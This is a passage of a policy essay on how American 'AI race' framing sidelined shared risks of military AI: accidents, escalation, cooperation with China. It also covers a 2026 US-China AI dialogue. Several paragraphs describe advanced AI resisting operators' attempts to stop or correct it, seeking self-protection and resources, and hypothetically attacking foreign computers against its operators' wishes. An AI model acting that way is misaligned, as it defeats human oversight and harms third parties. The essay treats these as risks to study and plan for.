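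The department also used "risk" for something its staff should take more of. It wanted a culture that "welcomes and rewards appropriate risk-taking," in which people learn by failing early and on a small scale. This is sensible advice for a slow organisation testing aircraft maintenance software, but it is less helpful for a system that might start a fight by mistake, because such a failure may not stay small. Later in the document, the department uses the word in its ordinary sense when it promises to fund AI systems with "a lower risk of accidents."

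### A danger with an enemy behind it

Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* reported in February 2019 that the Pentagon had cast Chinese intelligent weapons as "an existential threat to the international order." The department's own wording was milder, saying that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI threatened to "destabilize the free and open international order."

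Allen and Chan's 2017 Belfer Center report had also used the word "existential," but to describe what superintelligence might do to humanity. Two examples are too few to show that the word's meaning was changing, though they do show that readers in Washington could encounter it in two different contexts, of which only the one about China involved an enemy.

Governments know how to deal with an enemy. They can spy on it, deter it or outspend it. Spying and deterrence don't work against accidents such as software faults, which have no intentions to discover or influence.

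Even when American officials wrote about unsafe AI, they sometimes treated it as a foreign problem. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field systems that were less rigorously tested than American ones and that "may be unsafe or unreliable," as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports. The prediction may well be right, and the commission also wrote that America's existing test methods were not good enough for AI. But a reader who remembers only the prediction will think of accidents mainly as something that rivals suffer or cause.

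### Remedies that one country could order alone

Allen ended his 2019 report for CNAS by advising Washington that American leadership in AI would take money, focus and policymakers willing to make large changes. He reasoned that American leaders have more power over their own country's competitiveness than over China's, and should set their priorities accordingly.

That is good advice about competitiveness, but it doesn't carry over to shared risk. If an accident with a Chinese AI system could start a war or spread malicious software around the world, Americans have an interest in how China tests its systems, even if they have little influence over that testing.

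Washington can adopt the usual remedies in race writing (research money, engineers, export controls) without asking Beijing, but a joint testing standard works only if Beijing agrees to it and complies. Analysts who write for American officials prefer recommendations those officials can carry out on their own.

In a race, some remedies for shared risks can also look like leaks. Horowitz noted that researchers who worried about algorithms failing in "high-leverage situations" published their findings openly, which made their algorithms easier to copy. He was explaining how quickly AI spreads between countries and did not object to the practice. But anyone who wanted to keep a lead could easily object, even though publishing safety findings is the right response to a shared risk.

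### Safety as a handicap

Scharre wrote in 2021 that senior defence leaders had at times described safety and ethics as "an encumbrance" that the United States had to deal with and its adversaries did not. Some people outside government agreed. The day after the Pentagon released its strategy, the National Security Institute (2019), a centre at George Mason University, asked its experts about it. One of them, Bryson Bort, who runs the security company SCYTHE, saw a "diametric tension" between "iterating slowly through ethical implications" and the department's call for transformative technology. His example was the Google employees who had refused to support Project Maven.

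Bort was talking about ethics, and Google's employees objected to the purpose of the work, not its reliability. Writers on the race often group such objections with concerns about reliability, although an engineer who wants another month to test a weapon is trying to make it work, while one who refuses to build it is not.

In a race, officials notice the month that a test takes because speed is easy to see. They may not notice the test's benefit, because the accident it prevents never happens and so never appears in their comparisons. The V-22's managers cut their tests for the same reason, though they were under budget pressure rather than competing with a rival.

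Scharre accepted that Russia and China cared less than the United States about ethics, safety and international law. He still thought that building military AI that does what its users intend would be a strength in the long run, even if testing took longer. His argument fits the race frame because it treats reliability as part of performance. It is strongest when the country that deploys an unsafe system suffers most of the harm. It is weaker for a cyber weapon that hits its target and then spreads to computers in twenty other countries, because its owner might count the operation as a success.

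### Five texts compared

If the race frame crowded out shared risks, writers who used it should have said much about falling behind and little about accidents, escalation and cooperation, and its critics should have done the reverse. The table compares five of the texts that shaped the debate. "Advanced AI" here means systems capable enough to resist their operators' attempts to stop or correct them.

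| Text | Falling behind | Accidents | Unintended escalation | Losing control of advanced AI | Cooperation with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2018 | Main subject | Set aside in a parenthesis | In passing, as a subject for later research | One sentence on Bostrom, then "beyond the scope" | None |
| Department of Defense, 2018 | Main reason for the strategy | Yes, with research to prevent them | One clause | None | Open research and dialogue, but no rival named |
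| Allen for CNAS, 2019 | Main concern | None | Only as a worry of Chinese officials | None | Only as a Chinese proposal |
| Scharre, 2019 | Yes, but rushing is the greater danger | Main subject | Yes | Dismissed | Yes, including China and Russia |
| Scharre, 2021 | Yes, mainly as an economic matter | Main subject | Main subject | None | Yes |

All five discuss falling behind. Their treatment of accidents, escalation and cooperation mostly fits the explanation that race framing left little place for shared risks, since Scharre, who rejected the race narrative, wrote far more about these topics than Horowitz or Allen did.

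The Pentagon's strategy fits this pattern less well. The department justified it by pointing to rivals, yet it planned to study the "emergent effects" that can arise when two or more AI systems interact, which is how an accident between armed forces might begin. It proposed international research on AI safety to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents," and promised to share its safety procedures with other nations. It also cited its 2012 directive, issued five years before Putin's remark, which requires realistic testing so that autonomous weapons do not attack unintended targets. These commitments come near the end of the seventeen-page document, after the sections on adopting AI, working with industry and training staff, but they show that a strategy can make a race argument and still plan for shared risks.

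The race frame does not explain the column on advanced AI. Scharre criticized the frame in both his articles, yet neither covered the danger from advanced AI. When he warned in 2021 about "losing human control," he meant battles that move too fast for people to direct.

Five texts are a small sample, and the writers were not independent of one another. Allen and Scharre both wrote for CNAS, where Horowitz had also published. Horowitz was writing about the balance of power and Allen about what Chinese leaders believed, so neither had a duty to cover every AI risk. The omissions matter more as a pattern than individually, because so few other security writers of the time covered the missing risks.

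### The machines were weak

The opening of *Killer Apps*, which CNAS posted in April 2019, includes Scharre's sentence "there's no need to fear a robot uprising." He had just called the race narrative a mistaken view of AI's risks, so he is very unlikely to have got this idea from that narrative.

Scharre probably got this view from the AI of the time. Nearly all his evidence concerned machines that failed because they were stupid, such as a program that learned to move by falling over. He also recalled that the F-22 fighter's computers crashed when it first flew across the International Date Line, a failure that didn't involve AI. In 2017, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon had reported that deep neural networks were "immature" in reliability, maintainability and several other qualities engineers expect of a weapon. To resist its operators, a machine would have to understand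 that they were trying to stop it and find a way around them, which nothing Scharre described could do.

Some AI researchers were already working on the problem. In the same month that Horowitz published his article, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed a growing field of research on how people might control machines more intelligent than themselves. Everitt, Lea and Hutter listed problems such as giving a system the right goals and building one that would cooperate when people tried to correct a mistake in its design. They argued that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal, since both would help it reach that goal. But they also wrote that the AI systems of their day "solve only narrow sets of tasks."

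The forecasts they collected help explain why defence analysts set the subject aside. In surveys of AI researchers and other specialists, the median date for human-level or better AI ranged from 2040 to 2061. Horowitz had considered only the next two decades, to around 2038, so all of those dates fell outside his period.

This is a good reason to give loss of control a low priority, but not to leave it out. With a median of 2045, half the respondents expected human-level AI sooner, some of them much sooner. Everitt and colleagues compared the problem to that of cities strengthening their buildings against earthquakes that will probably not come soon. Defence planners likewise prepare for nuclear attacks they consider very unlikely, and they start designing aircraft decades before anyone will fly them in a war.

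Later developments are better evidence that the weakness of the machines mattered. In the survey behind the 2061 date, researchers were asked when AI would do all tasks better than human workers. When 2,778 experts were asked a similar question in 2023, the date was 2047. By then the same security writers were turning to AI of this kind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND volume on the AI race that Horowitz co-edited, and a 2026 chapter by Scharre called "The AGI moment." In seven years, Scharre had gone from setting such machines aside to advising governments on them. American race talk did not fade over that period, so it cannot have been what kept the two men from the subject in 2018 and 2019.

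In 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that scholars of international relations had still written "overwhelmingly" about narrow AI, meaning systems restricted to particular tasks. By then, AI's limited abilities were no longer a good reason for this focus.

### Older habits, and doubts about China

Armed forces had also neglected safety in other technologies, where the AI race framing played no part. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, warned in August 2018 that the factors that make AI risky to operate "can be blind spots for militaries." It thought armed forces tended to concentrate on developing a capability and overlook what they would need to use it safely.

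Officials have neglected computer security in the same way. Scharre's *Killer Apps* describes a 2018 investigation by government auditors, who found that people could break into American weapons systems with "relatively simple" tools and techniques. The Pentagon officials responsible for these weapons had not known about the weaknesses, and some dismissed the tests as unrealistic. Since officials could ignore flaws that an enemy could exploit immediately, they could also have ignored a danger that might be decades away, even without a race narrative.

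Some analysts also doubted that the worry was shared. Allen thought AI researchers in China seemed less concerned about autonomous weapons than those in the West, though he called the evidence limited. He cited Jeffrey Ding's finding that only three of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the 2015 open letter worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. Someone who believes only Americans care about a problem has little reason to propose solving it together. But a letter written in English by a Western organisation is a poor measure of Chinese opinion, and Allen had found plenty of concern in his own conversations with officials in Beijing.

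Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, showed that a security writer could put the shared risk of accidents first. In *Technology Roulette*, which CNAS published in late May 2018, he told defence officials that "superiority is not synonymous with security" and that complex new technologies would produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage."

Danzig's funding may partly explain why he was an exception. Open Philanthropy, which has also funded CSET, made a grant in August 2017 that allowed him to write the report, then gave CNAS another $400,352 so that he could keep presenting his ideas to officials. It also helped pay for Scharre's 2021 article. Two of the most prominent security texts about shared risk therefore had a sponsor from outside the defence world that was already interested in the subject. This does not weaken their arguments, but it suggests that defence money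 alone might not have produced the texts. The audience was willing to listen. According to CNAS, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and managers from two government research agencies joined Danzig at the launch, which Scharre hosted.

### Arms control grew out of an arms race

The Cold War is the best evidence that race framing alone does not stop people from seeing a danger to both sides. American officials believed, largely correctly, that they were in an arms race with the Soviet Union, yet they still negotiated with Moscow. In *Killer Apps*, Scharre recalled that the two governments had cooperated to limit some especially destabilising kinds of nuclear delivery system.

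By the 1950s, photographs of Hiroshima had made it easy to see that a nuclear war would devastate even the winner. Washington and Moscow still did not seriously limit their rivalry until after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both had been testing nuclear weapons for over a decade. AI had caused no comparable disaster or crisis by 2019. The deaths Scharre could cite came from cars with faulty autopilots, and nobody saw those crashes as a danger shared by rival countries.

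Missiles were also easier to limit than AI systems, because each side could count the other's. A senior scholar at a Chinese military think tank told Allen that he would support "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cyber security and military robots, but thought this would be uniquely difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. The 2025 Perry World House volume concluded that traditional arms control is "ill-suited for AGI." One alternative it proposed was an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

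"Arms race" recalls the Cold War, a contest that could have killed everyone, and the treaties that followed. Many officials preferred "technology race" or "strategic competition," which recall the industrial revolution or the space race, in which the loser became poorer or embarrassed and the winner was unharmed. If the choice of words affected how much people thought about shared danger, these terms may have made that danger easier to forget, even though they were more accurate.

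### The dialogue of September 2026

By September 2026, race talk was as strong as ever, with President Trump proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins. This provided a natural test, because if the race frame left no room for shared risk, the two governments should not have been discussing such risk with each other.

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News called the arrangement an "AI safety channel." The next exchange was due by November. The arrangement gave the two countries a forum, which China's State Council had not proposed in 2017 when its plan promised to "jointly cope with global challenges."

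The agreement shows that a government can talk of winning and still accept that some dangers need the rival's help. It is less clear how far the agreement extends to loss of control. If an AI system attacked foreign computers against its operators' wishes, their government could use an incident channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. The channel would be just as useful for an ordinary military misunderstanding, an older worry. The two sides also described the talks differently. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence," but its own statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). To an American official, "super intelligence" might mean a machine that nobody can control, or simply the goal of the race.

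Rendall and colleagues, writing at about the same time, kept the language of a race but included loss of control among the three dangers they saw in racing to superintelligence. The other two, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. If the machines escaped everyone's control, a country could build superintelligence first and still lose. Rendall and colleagues wrote that any analysis that ignores this possibility is "drastically incomplete," a description that would apply to all five texts in the table.

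They wanted Washington to improve AI safety on its own as well as through cooperation, rather than simply wait for China to agree. Acting alone would make sense even if the dialogue fails, because a government that tests its own systems properly lowers the shared risk. Through dialogue, the two governments could also agree, for example, on which tests a system must pass before either side connects it to weapons.
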